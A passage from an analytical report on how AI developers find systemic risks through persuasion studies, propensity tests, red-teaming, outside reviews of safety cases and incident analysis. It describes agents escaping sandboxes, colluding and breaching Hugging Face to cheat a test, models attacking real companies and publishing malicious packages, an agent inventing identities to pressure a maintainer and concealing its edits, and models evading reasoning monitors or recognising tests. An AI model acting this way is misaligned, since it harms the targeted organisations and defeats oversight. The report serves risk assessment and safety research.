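| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About eight more hours, with the AI as sparring partner | 9.7 |
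| AI systems | Instructions to argue with information | About 13 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person over the comparison group, and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence.

The advantage seems to come mostly from volume. The AI systems replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When limited to human length and speed, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. The persuasive power that a developer should list therefore depends partly on an affordance, namely the message length and speed that a platform allows. Worryingly, false claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones.

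These results suggest that a model could replace skilled human persuaders, which is one stage of a manipulation scenario, but they don't establish how much harm would follow. The participants were paid volunteers who typically chatted for 14 minutes, and a foreign government would have to get millions of strangers to do the same. When the researchers contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, so a single conversation probably matters most shortly before a vote.

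Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that a misaligned model could try to persuade the person who audits it. The fading of persuasive effects over time would offer little protection, because the auditor would need to stay convinced only long enough to approve something. Their experiments did not test this, and a trained auditor may be harder to persuade than a survey participant. Still, a developer that lists only election campaigns under "manipulation" in its risk inventory has missed a plausible scenario.

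### Attacks without a request

A test of what a model tends to do must give it a chance to misbehave without asking it to. AISI ran such a test on GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Astra carried out a complete supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The targets were simulated and outside the scope of the task, and AISI had switched off the classifiers designed to block such activity. Astra still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to make the permitted scope explicit.

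The percentages count completed attacks, so they reflect skill as well as tendency and don't show that Astra is almost five times as inclined to attack as Sol. If both models had tried in 40% of runs, for example, Astra could have reached 29.2% by succeeding in 73% of its attempts and Sol 6.3% by succeeding in about 16%. However, AISI found that Astra engaged in a range of unsanctioned activities more often than the earlier models, so skill probably doesn't explain the whole difference. A developer should also ask how often each model attempted an attack.

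Astra also often asked for permission before attacking. The reply was an automated instruction to use its best judgement, which Astra sometimes treated as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A developer that assumes an approval step works whenever the agent asks could easily miss this scenario.

In its own alignment tests, by contrast, OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. In one simulation of 54,218 tasks, OpenAI recorded 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

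Both results may be right, because propensity depends on the situation. OpenAI's figure covers a broad range of tasks, while AISI tested one kind of temptation and drew on information from earlier incidents. If one real task in 10,000 resembled AISI's, then at AISI's rate, and without classifiers, Astra would complete about 29 attacks per million tasks, compared with roughly 630 serious flags per million in OpenAI's simulation. The attacks would be rarer but might well account for more of the harm. Averaging the two results would hide this, so the inventory needs a scenario for the kind of situation AISI tested.

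Tests of behaviour also matter for misuse, because they can show whether a model refuses harmful requests. In February 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were more open to harmful misuse in some settings where they operated a computer. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* quotes the company as saying that this included knowingly supporting efforts towards chemical weapons "in small ways". A developer therefore can't assume that a model will refuse as reliably when it controls a computer as when it doesn't, although the finding does not show that either model would have made a successful attack more likely.

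### Why failure and good behaviour are different evidence

When a model fails a capability test, testers can try again with better tools and a bigger budget. Because they are trying to make it succeed, each further failure makes it more likely that the model lacks the ability. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation on real software and hardware, Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for Sol, but neither model solved any "Elite" challenges. A developer could reasonably set aside a scenario that needs Elite skill, provided the testers put in as much effort as the attacker would.

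Testers also have to check where the model failed. On another AISI range, which simulates an industrial control system, Mythos Preview got stuck in the sections made up of ordinary office computers. Its failure was therefore weak evidence about whether it could sabotage industrial equipment, which is the important question for the water company.

Cheating makes capability scores harder to interpret. The Decoder reports that all five models in one set of AISI cyber tests broke the rules, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. A model that reaches the answer by a forbidden shortcut may lack the skill the test was meant to measure, or it may have the skill and use the shortcut anyway. Testers can exclude those runs from the capability score but should keep them as evidence of behaviour.

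When a model behaves well in a behavioural test, testers learn mainly about the situations they tried. Applying more pressure doesn't solve this, because a model's reaction to heavy pressure may differ from what it does unprompted. Testers can vary the situations, but they can't cover them all. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported that none of the models AISI had tested by December 2025 showed harmful spontaneous behaviour. Nine months later, AISI published its findings on Astra. Newer models and new tests may both have contributed to the change. Anthropic ran newly developed tests on Opus 4.5 when the model was already in wide use, so at least some of the weakness had probably been there all along.

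### When a model recognises the test

A good result is even weaker evidence if the model can tell it is being tested. In a hypothetical case, a model misbehaves in 1% of real situations of a certain kind. If it can't recognise a test, its chance of getting through 1,000 test runs without misbehaving is less than one in 10,000. But if it recognises the test in 900 of those runs and behaves perfectly in all of them, only the other 100 provide any information, and the chance rises to about 37%. More runs would help only if the model failed to recognise some of them.

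Agents can learn a good deal about where they are being tested. In April 2026, AISI reported that, despite its countermeasures, an agent inside one of its sealed test environments had identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation of its Astra results. Signs of a test could have made Astra hold back, while treating the people in the scenario as unreal could have made it attack more freely. The 29.2% figure is therefore a poor estimate of what would happen in real use, but AISI's review of the transcripts and earlier incidents suggests that similar behaviour is possible outside a simulation. That possibility is enough reason to include the scenario in a risk inventory, and a result of 0% would not have justified removing it.

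Testers look for signs that a model knows it is being tested by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. This check may become less reliable. OpenAI found that Astra-class models could evade the systems that monitor their reasoning, mainly when testers instructed them to. This is a capability result, and OpenAI has not reported that Astra does it by choice. But it weakens the common reassurance that testers found no sign of test awareness in a model's reasoning.

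Capability tests are less exposed to this problem, but a model that recognises a test could still deliberately do badly. The Code's drafters count this as a form of deception. Testers can try to counter it by rewarding success or training the model further on the task, but they have no equally direct way to make a model show how it would behave unobserved. More realistic tests would help, but they are harder to contain. AISI found that agents had acted against real people and organisations on the internet in 10 of 122 runs of one cyber challenge.

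### Combining capability triggers with safety benchmarks

*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) proposes that regulators test both capability and propensity before deciding which models pose systemic risk, since the two are different. Vanschoren, an outside expert, wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, and the Commission has not adopted the proposal as its position.

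Vanschoren would combine a capability trigger with a safety trigger. Capability benchmarks measure a model's general abilities, while safety benchmarks test more directly for harmful output and behaviour, such as helping with a cyberattack or deceiving people. He argues that a model can be dangerous without being among the most capable, and that a highly capable model is not necessarily high-risk.

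To keep costs down, he suggests two tiers of testing. Every general-purpose model would go through inexpensive capability tests and a quick check for manipulation and loss of control. Models that fell below a set capability level and showed no warning signs would normally need no further safety benchmarks. The rest would go on to detailed tests for particular systemic risks. So would any model intended for a sensitive use such as medical diagnosis or critical infrastructure, whatever its capability.

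The second trigger would be useful for a model that is slightly behind the frontier but unusually likely to help criminals. It fits the AI Act less easily, because the Act defines systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Commission can designate other models with equivalent capabilities or impact, but a harmful tendency alone might not be enough for designation.

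Vanschoren accepts that benchmarks for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage, and that fixed tests miss unforeseen problems and go out of date. He suggests reviewing them every six months. His main example for loss of control, METR's measure of the length of tasks an agent can complete, is a capability test. It shows whether a model could work alone for hours, but not whether it would resist being switched off.

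The proposal also leaves unclear what should happen when a highly capable model passes every safety benchmark. If classification required both triggers, a model that recognised the tests and behaved well could avoid the stricter rules. It would be safer if either trigger were enough to put a model under those rules, so that a good safety score could never cancel a high capability score. Developers could apply the same rule to their own inventories by keeping open any scenario a model is capable of carrying out until they have better evidence against it than good behaviour in a test.

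## Red-teaming and outside experts

A fixed test measures what its designers thought to measure, so it rarely reveals a scenario that nobody has imagined. Developers therefore ask testers to probe a model in any way they can think of, and ask specialists what its abilities would mean in a laboratory or a hospital. A few developers have also let outsiders criticise their threat models. How much these methods add to a developer's list of risks depends on whom it invites, what it shows them and whether they can publish unwelcome findings.

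### Known scenarios and unlisted ones

Red-teaming can test a known scenario or search for new risks. In a test of a known scenario, the tester has a target, such as getting the model to help a novice with one stage of a biological attack. The developer learns whether that is possible and how much effort it takes. In open-ended red-teaming, the tester gets the model and its tools but no target, and reports anything that could do harm at scale. New entries in the inventory should come mainly from open-ended red-teaming, although a tester with a target may also find something new by chance.

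A developer can decide in advance when to stop checking a known scenario, for instance once testers have spent more time and money than the attacker in that scenario could spend. Open-ended testing has no such stopping point, but a statistical rule called the Good–Turing estimate offers a rough guide. Suppose testers have logged 40 problems of 25 kinds, and 12 of those kinds have come up only once. Dividing 12 by 40 gives about a 30% chance that the next problem will be of a new kind, so it is too early to stop. The estimate counts trivial problems the same as grave ones, and it holds only while the same sort of people keep testing in the same way. If the developer replaced half its security engineers with nurses and bank clerks, new kinds of problem might well start to appear again.

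Few company frameworks describe the open-ended testing that the EU Code requires, but METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, does. METR does not present the template as its own recommendation. A developer following the template runs light tests at set points, such as after each later phase of training, before new teams get access and before the model gets new tools. That last test seems especially useful, because new tools can create risks even if the model has not changed.

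### Following one finding

In a hypothetical example of this process, a developer is about to let its model place orders with suppliers. One of the open-ended testers, a hospital pharmacist, tells the agent that a delivery of an antibiotic will be late. The agent orders six months' supply instead of the usual one month's. The pharmacist knows that hospitals can turn a delay into a shortage by stocking up, whereas an engineer might have thought the order prudent. She records the model version, the instructions and the tools.

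A colleague repeats the test 50 times with different wording, and the agent over-orders 20 times. Without the late delivery, it over-orders once in 50 runs. METR's template requires tests to be reproducible, but failing to reproduce this result would not have disproved it. A behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs has about a 60% chance of not appearing in 50 repeats, so it would be better to keep an unreproduced finding on file as unconfirmed than to delete it.

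Next, the team judges severity. One overstocked hospital is a nuisance, but if all 300 hospitals in a country use the agent and hear of the same delay, 40% of them, or 120, each order six months' supply. The other 180 order one month's supply as usual, bringing the total to 900 months' worth, three times the normal amount. Patients at the hospitals that suppliers reach last may then go without. METR's template covers how fast a harm arrives, whether anyone can remedy it and whether it could spread along the value chain, and this harm arrives fast and spreads easily.

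The team then looks for an existing scenario that covers the finding. Nobody intends the shortage, so it isn't misuse, and staff can still correct or switch off every agent, so it hardly counts as loss of control. The team therefore writes a new scenario under public health. It may still decide that the risk is not systemic, because simple ordering software can also overreact to a late delivery. In one version of METR's template, the developer explains in its model cards why it included or excluded each risk, so an outsider could challenge that decision.

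Finally, the team builds a test in which 300 copies of the agent compete for a limited stock, and counts how many hospitals run out. Testers can now run it on every new model, and the pharmacist can go back to looking for other risks.

### What happened to some real findings

A report can include a finding that falls outside its scope. Anthropic limited its February 2026 sabotage report to harm caused largely by a model's own actions, but the report also included results from new tests in which, as Axios reported, two Claude models knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons. This finding concerns misuse, and it may change nothing unless someone passes it on to the people who maintain the misuse scenarios.

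An outside test can also change a risk rating without changing the list of scenarios. ai.rud.is attributes Anthropic's higher misalignment rating in August 2026 mainly to the UK government test in which Mythos 5 acted against real targets. But the eight pathways to catastrophe that Zvi reproduces from the August report are the same ones Anthropic used in February. None plainly covers an agent that attacks strangers' computers while pursuing an ordinary task. That behaviour seems to deserve its own entry, though it was reasonable for Anthropic to want to review the transcripts first.

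Other findings clarify what an existing scenario depends on. METR (2026) had a researcher work inside Anthropic for several weeks to test the software that monitors the company's AI agents. The researcher acted in place of a misbehaving model and got past the existing monitors with modest effort. However, monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to get past the monitors as the researcher did. A developer should keep the scenario and record with it the assumption that somebody can still read the model's reasoning.

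### Whom developers consult, and when

Anthropic says that it uses feedback from outside specialists to make its risk identification more robust, and that the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI and METR have tested its models. Biosecurity specialists often help to build the tests. SecureBio helped to develop several of the biological evaluations for Mythos Preview, including long virology tasks designed with Deloitte and Signature Science, according to the *SecureBio* page of an outside summary of the evaluations.

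Expert knowledge matters here because a layperson could hardly judge the answers. *CB Threat Models*, another page of the summary, reports that Mythos Preview had probably crossed Anthropic's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, partly because it gave specific, usable information that saved even experts substantial time.

But specialists who design a test for a listed threat have little opportunity to question the list, and those who come in at the end have even less. Andrew Weber, a senior fellow at the Council on Strategic Risks, reviewed an Anthropic report on misuse before its release and called the findings "chilling", according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. A reviewer at that stage can correct an interpretation but can do little about cases the company never looked for.

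National-security agencies have a different role because some of the relevant knowledge is secret. OpenAI cites this secrecy as one reason for leaving nuclear weapons off its main list. Government specialists could tell a developer that a scenario is realistic without explaining why. This is useful, but the developer then has to record a conclusion based on evidence that neither it nor the public can check.

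People who might be harmed are the least assured of being consulted. The EU Code's suggested ways to gather general information about a risk include expert interviews and panels, as well as surveys, community consultations and other participatory research into how models affect people, including vulnerable groups. These are examples rather than separate duties, so a developer could rely on literature reviews and forecasts and never speak to a patient or a benefits claimant. METR's template leaves the choice of method just as open, since it simply lists "model-independent information" among its sources.

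Relying only on specialists is a bigger problem for some risks than for others. A survey of the public would add little to a scenario about enriched uranium. But people who become emotionally dependent on chatbots or receive unfair credit scores may notice the harm long before specialists do. They are also more likely to object when a developer calls it minor.

Developers should publish how many hours outside experts spent testing a model, as well as how many experts took part, because the chance of finding a problem depends on the total hours. If a serious problem comes to light, on average, once in 200 hours of open-ended testing, ten specialists who each spend an eight-hour day on the model have about a 33% chance of finding it. With a 40-hour week each, their chance rises to about 86%. The number of experts and the names of their organisations would be the same in both cases.

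Developers should also describe which version of the model the testers used. In METR's template, independent evaluators have access to a model's most capable versions, its reasoning, and versions with minimal safeguards. A tester who has only the public version may spend most of their time finding out what the filters block.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

Reviewers can also examine the argument that connects the test results to a risk rating. METR has done this for Anthropic several times. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Opus 4.6, found the evidence generally clear but identified places where more analysis would help. METR published that review in two versions because it expected Anthropic to revise the report.

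METR was more critical of the chapter on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had rated the risk as very low. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because most of its autonomy tests had become too easy to be informative. The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

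METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several faults with the survey. The lowest answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 1% and another who thought it was 45% would have given the same answer, so the responses could not justify calling the risk very low. The survey's title and wording also suggested that it was meant to rule the capability out. METR doubted that employees could judge the matter accurately, because its own trials with software developers had shown that people find it hard to estimate AI's effect on their work.

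Five of the 16 employees initially gave an answer other than "Unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had been considering an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It did not contact the employees whose answers implied a low risk. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the five, though it had only summaries of the conversations. It also found that one of them had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic was wrong to report that no participant thought the model met the threshold.

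METR's objection to the threat model matters more for risk identification. Anthropic argued that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research and was not very close to doing so. METR replied that AI could speed up progress dramatically even if people still did part of the work. For example, AI systems might do all the engineering, run every experiment and analyse the results, while humans chose the direction.

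A hypothetical example shows how large this gap could be. If researchers spend 10% of their time choosing what to study and 90% doing the research, and AI makes the second part 20 times faster, a project takes 14.5% of its former time (0.1 + 0.9/20). Research then goes almost seven times as fast without being fully automated. Shortages of computing power would probably reduce the gain, but a developer that watches only for full automation could still miss most of the acceleration.

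METR also wanted an explicit argument for treating AI research as an early warning for other fields. Anthropic assumed that models would automate AI research before research in other fields, such as weapons. METR thought this was probably right, but the rating covered research in every field, so it depended on that assumption.

Despite these objections, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. METR (2026) explained that it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. Its own evaluations persuaded it, along with the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any key field. This conclusion was reasonable, but it depended on evidence from public use that Anthropic could not have had when it decided to release the model.

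METR expected Anthropic to correct the survey result and removed that objection from its updated review, but it kept the objection about acceleration. The July version of Anthropic's scaling policy does include a threshold for acceleration. A model crosses it if it could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in pace for reasons that probably include automation. If the computing power effectively available for AI normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the pace would mean 81-fold growth, because two years of progress would fit into one.

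The doubling rule covers much of what worried METR, whether or not METR's review prompted it. In August, according to The Next Web, Anthropic reported that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. This addresses METR's concern more directly than another statement about full automation would. But the rule still gives a developer no formal trigger until the pace of research doubles or the developer expects it to. METR suggested tracking earlier signs, such as research spending and gains in algorithmic efficiency, which would give more warning.

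### A review with little inside access

In April 2026, reviewers from Arcadia Impact, SaferAI and City St George's, University of London, published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In its safety case, Google DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by "scheming", or covertly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend.

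DeepMind argues that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it were as stealthy as the most skilled humans and had at least a basic awareness of its own situation. Tests showed that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities, so DeepMind concludes that it could not cause such harm. The conclusion follows if both claims are right, but even perfect tests would not support it if a model could do severe harm without great stealth.

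Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They first read it and noted their concerns separately, to avoid influencing one another. Then they used a method called Assurance 2.0 to examine the claims, the links between them and any doubts that could overturn them. They also drew up their own pathways to harm and developed three arguments against DeepMind's conclusion.

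They tested the claim about stealth by looking for severe harm that had not required stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In both cases, ordinary controls failed to stop one bad change by people with privileged access.

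The Knight Capital loss is below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike loss is well above it. Both were accidents, and DeepMind could fairly reply that its case concerned deliberate scheming. The examples are still relevant because DeepMind had also claimed that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind described its evidence for this as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found that the paper offered only a short analogy with human employees.

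The reviewers also found that much of the case's scope was undefined. DeepMind did not specify how bad "severe harm" had to be, or whether "the model" included its tools and memory. It limited the case to internal deployment but did not make clear whether that meant DeepMind alone or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. It was also unclear whether the case covered honest mistakes, or people misusing a scheming model. Misuse of a scheming model falls outside the risk categories in DeepMind's framework.

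DeepMind clarified what it meant by its main claim before the project began and could comment on a draft near the end. With so little contact, the reviewers often could not tell whether the company had skipped an analysis or just not published it. Their review is therefore stronger evidence of gaps in the published case than of gaps in DeepMind's knowledge. They praised the company for setting out its argument unusually clearly and releasing its tests, without which they could not have done the review.

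### How independent the reviewers are

METR had better access than the reviewers of DeepMind's case, but it was less free to publish.

| Review | People and time | What reviewers see | Developer's control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on automated research | A small team, 52 days from official start to final versions | The report, non-public material and answers to questions | A general veto, which Anthropic did not use |
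| DeepMind's safety case | Six people, about four person-months | Public documents and one clarification | An opportunity to comment on a draft |
| Mandatory reviews under Anthropic's policy | 30 days | The full report, except where the law requires redactions | Protection of confidential information only |

Anthropic redacted nothing from METR's review of the automated research chapter, but it could have vetoed publication. A veto limits what readers can learn from a series of published reviews even if the developer never uses it, because they cannot be sure that a harsher review would have appeared. Anthropic reduced this problem by allowing METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it had never come out. METR wants future agreements to let developers redact reviews but not block them.

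Anthropic's policy would give reviewers more freedom, but it rarely makes a review compulsory. For a review to be compulsory, the report must cover a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research, which GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls "a very high bar", and the redactions must be so extensive that outsiders could not meaningfully assess the conclusion. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request a review at any time. It had not done so for the August report, and Zvi thinks it should at least do so for the next one.

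The August report included a review by Claude. Zvi notes that the review raised a concern he shares, that a company that knows what it will measure may end up training models to do well on those measures. Claude may be useful for proofreading, but a model cannot provide independent assurance about whether models like itself are misaligned.

Anthropic also selects its outside reviewers, after consulting its board and with the Trust's approval. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and the people involved must have no close personal ties to its staff. The policy gives teams that depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies as an example of whom to avoid. Read literally, this wording would allow a team that earned 80% of its income from them. Such a team might well be honest, but it would have a reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

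It is harder for outside experts to avoid relying on the developer's word. When METR evaluated GPT-5, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" about the model and the tests. METR wrote in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that the answers made it more confident that its results were not misleading. Outsiders can't easily find out for themselves how a company trained a model, so they may have to accept some of what it tells them. They should mark which conclusions depend on those answers, as METR tried to do when it relied on non-public material in its review of automated research.

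Time also limits outside reviews. METR published its review of the automated research chapter in May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced the much more capable Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. A 30-day limit would produce more timely reviews but leave less time than either METR or DeepMind's reviewers had. One solution would be to review the threat models separately from any release, since a list of pathways changes much more slowly than the AI models do. Reviewers could spend three months on the list and then use the 30 days to check what is new.

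Anthropic may also divide a report among reviewers with different specialities. This makes sense for technical detail, but a biologist who reads only the weapons chapter and a computer scientist who reads only the misalignment chapter could both miss a scenario that combines the two. At least one reviewer should therefore read the whole report.

Even free and well-informed reviewers can share a mistaken assumption. Suppose five biologists each have a 30% chance of overlooking a particular route to a weapon. If their oversights are independent, the chance that all five miss it is about 0.2%. But if they all dismiss the route because they believe beginners cannot manage the laboratory work, and there is a 20% chance that this belief is wrong, the chance that all five wrongly dismiss it is at least 20%. Adding five more biologists who believe the same thing would not reduce that chance. The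 experts in SaferAI's Delphi study could also have shared a mistaken assumption, even though they gave their first estimates separately.

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) challenge this belief, arguing that safety assessments rely too heavily on "tacit knowledge", the practical skill that people supposedly have to learn by doing. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. A single success shows that this is possible but not how often people fail, and few beginners in the 2025 laboratory trial completed the core tasks with or without AI. Still, showing that a scenario is possible is often enough reason to keep it in a risk inventory.

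Reviewers the company did not choose may be more willing to question such assumptions. MCNAIR published its own review of Anthropic's chemical and biological risk assessment for Claude Mythos 5.1 and urged the company to work with third parties on new tests and independent risk assessments. As far as the reviewers knew, Anthropic had added no automated test for its higher weapons threshold since May 2026. A developer could go further by asking a specialist who disagrees with its main assumption to write a scenario in which that assumption is false.

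## Incidents and monitoring as evidence of missed risks

After an incident, developers can also check their earlier risk inventory to see what they missed or misjudged. The risk may have been missing, or listed without a scenario for the route the harm took. Or staff may have written the scenario but judged it too unlikely, or trusted a safeguard that failed. Each of these errors needs a different correction.

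The incidents below, from 2025 and 2026, all fall under risk categories that the EU Code listed in July 2025. Developers had mostly missed the routes through which these incidents happened, such as a shared software server, a test environment run by a partner and a platform for contractors.

### A state-backed espionage campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to try to break into about 30 organisations. A few of the attempts succeeded. The attackers told the model it was working for a legitimate security company and split the operation into tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at only a few decision points.

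This was misuse, since people supplied the aim and chose the targets. The Code had already named cyber offence as a risk four months earlier, and Anthropic's scaling policy at the time identified cyber operations as a capability to investigate, though it set no threshold for them.

The incident is a good reason to re-examine one of the numerical estimates, although one campaign can't refute an estimate of average damage. SaferAI's cyber study estimated that espionage by top state agencies would do less damage with AI than without it, perhaps because AI would mislead skilled attackers. Claude did sometimes mislead the group in this incident, for example by inventing login details, but the group still found it worth using.

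Anthropic banned the accounts, notified the organisations affected and improved its tools for detecting such campaigns. The incident changed its monitoring more than its list of risks, since its scaling policy still has no threshold for people using its models to carry out cyberattacks.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could exploit software flaws. The test ran with reduced safeguards in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got out through a shared server that supplied them with software packages. They also used the server as a message board to exchange discoveries and divide up the work. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for material that would help them pass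 the test.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack. In a blog post with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that within four hours the agents had a way to cheat on every task, and that they spent the following days trying to get the scorer to accept it. They had read online that the scorer also checked how an agent had found its answer, but OpenAI's version did not, so the effort was pointless.

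Nobody had asked for an attack on Hugging Face, so this was misalignment. OpenAI identified four patterns behind it:

- reward hacking, or earning a good score in a way the testers did not intend;
- persistence on tasks that seemed impossible;
- unauthorised communication between agents;
- agents adopting goals from one another.

Tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board.

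Parts of this scenario had been foreseen. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards against misalignment when staff used highly cyber-capable models internally at large scale. The Code's appendix listed collusion between AI systems as a source of risk. METR had published "AI models can be dangerous before public deployment" in January 2025. But according to OpenAI's technical report, the sandbox controls were meant to stop unauthorised network traffic and make it traceable. The report's description of these controls does not mention agents in separate tests pooling their work, which is what made the attack so effective.

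OpenAI now advises organisations to stop assuming that sophisticated attacks need continuous human direction or are limited by human attention. It expects attackers to use groups of agents deliberately. Developers therefore have a new misuse scenario to write, based on an incident of misalignment.

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model that had driven most of the attack. It tightened the isolation of its sandboxes and set out to monitor the reasoning of every model with tools. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. OpenAI also created a test of how readily models compromise infrastructure outside their task, and extended its alignment tests to models it never releases. It has changed its tests and procedures substantially, but its published list of tracked risks has not changed in the same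 way.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI had improved the monitor using what it learned from this incident, which makes the result less reassuring. In October, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee ran a better test, spending three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring. METR says they found several new vulnerabilities.

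### Anthropic's breaches during testing

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026.

In each test, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. The instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in a partner's test environment gave it access.

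Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional one, and obtained several hundred rows of data. It recognised that the company was real and carried on. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it realised the target was real. Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software registry, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. The model then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's systems.

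In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models kept describing the internet as a simulation. In a later assessment, it withdrew that explanation and found two forms of misalignment: recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

The evidence came partly from rerunning Mythos 5 from points in the original record. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but behaved much the same, and it stopped the attack only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same outputs without the earlier context were also much more likely to recognise a real system. The internal model's good behaviour looked less reliable after reruns, because it continued the attack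 in most of them.

This suggests that developers should treat the first classification of an incident as provisional. If Anthropic had stopped in July, it might have added a scenario about badly configured networks but not one about models whose reasoning justifies continuing.

Anthropic had already described milder versions of both behaviours, and does not consider the incidents a new kind of misalignment. But it did not anticipate them in its tests before release. It had never given a model a cyber exercise that had mixed signals about whether the setting was real and no solution within the permitted limits. Anthropic also concedes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its security work in the spring had overlooked evaluations, particularly those run by other organisations. It had considered what a model might do inside the company but paid too little attention to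 what one might do at a partner organisation.

In one such exercise in the new tests, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The figures are uncertain because the newer models were willing to do so only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated.

Anthropic also paused external cyber tests and some higher-risk training, and raised its overall misalignment rating. Partners must now verify that the sandbox is sealed, confirm that each task is solvable and tell the model what it must not do. If the network turns out to be open, an instruction such as "do not access the internet" still applies, but a model that was told there is no internet may start to doubt that anything it sees is real.

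A new monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model reasoned that it was in a simulation and the monitor accepted that argument. A model's own judgement and a monitor that relies on its reasoning can therefore fail together. Anthropic's real-time blocking monitors, however, caught the behaviour reliably.

### AISI's live-internet runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its agents internet access to measure what they could do with the resources of a real attacker. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models in July 2026. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

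In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the change, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. It overstepped in nine of its 43 runs (21%), while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 (3%). These percentages are poor estimates of how often each model misbehaves, because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them.

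This was misalignment in pursuit of an assigned task. AISI knew that open internet access carried a risk and had accepted it for earlier generations of models. It admits that it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as the models improved, and that it had not anticipated how severe the behaviour would be. A developer could guard against outdated decisions of this kind by giving each one an expiry date, or by ending it automatically whenever a more capable model arrives.

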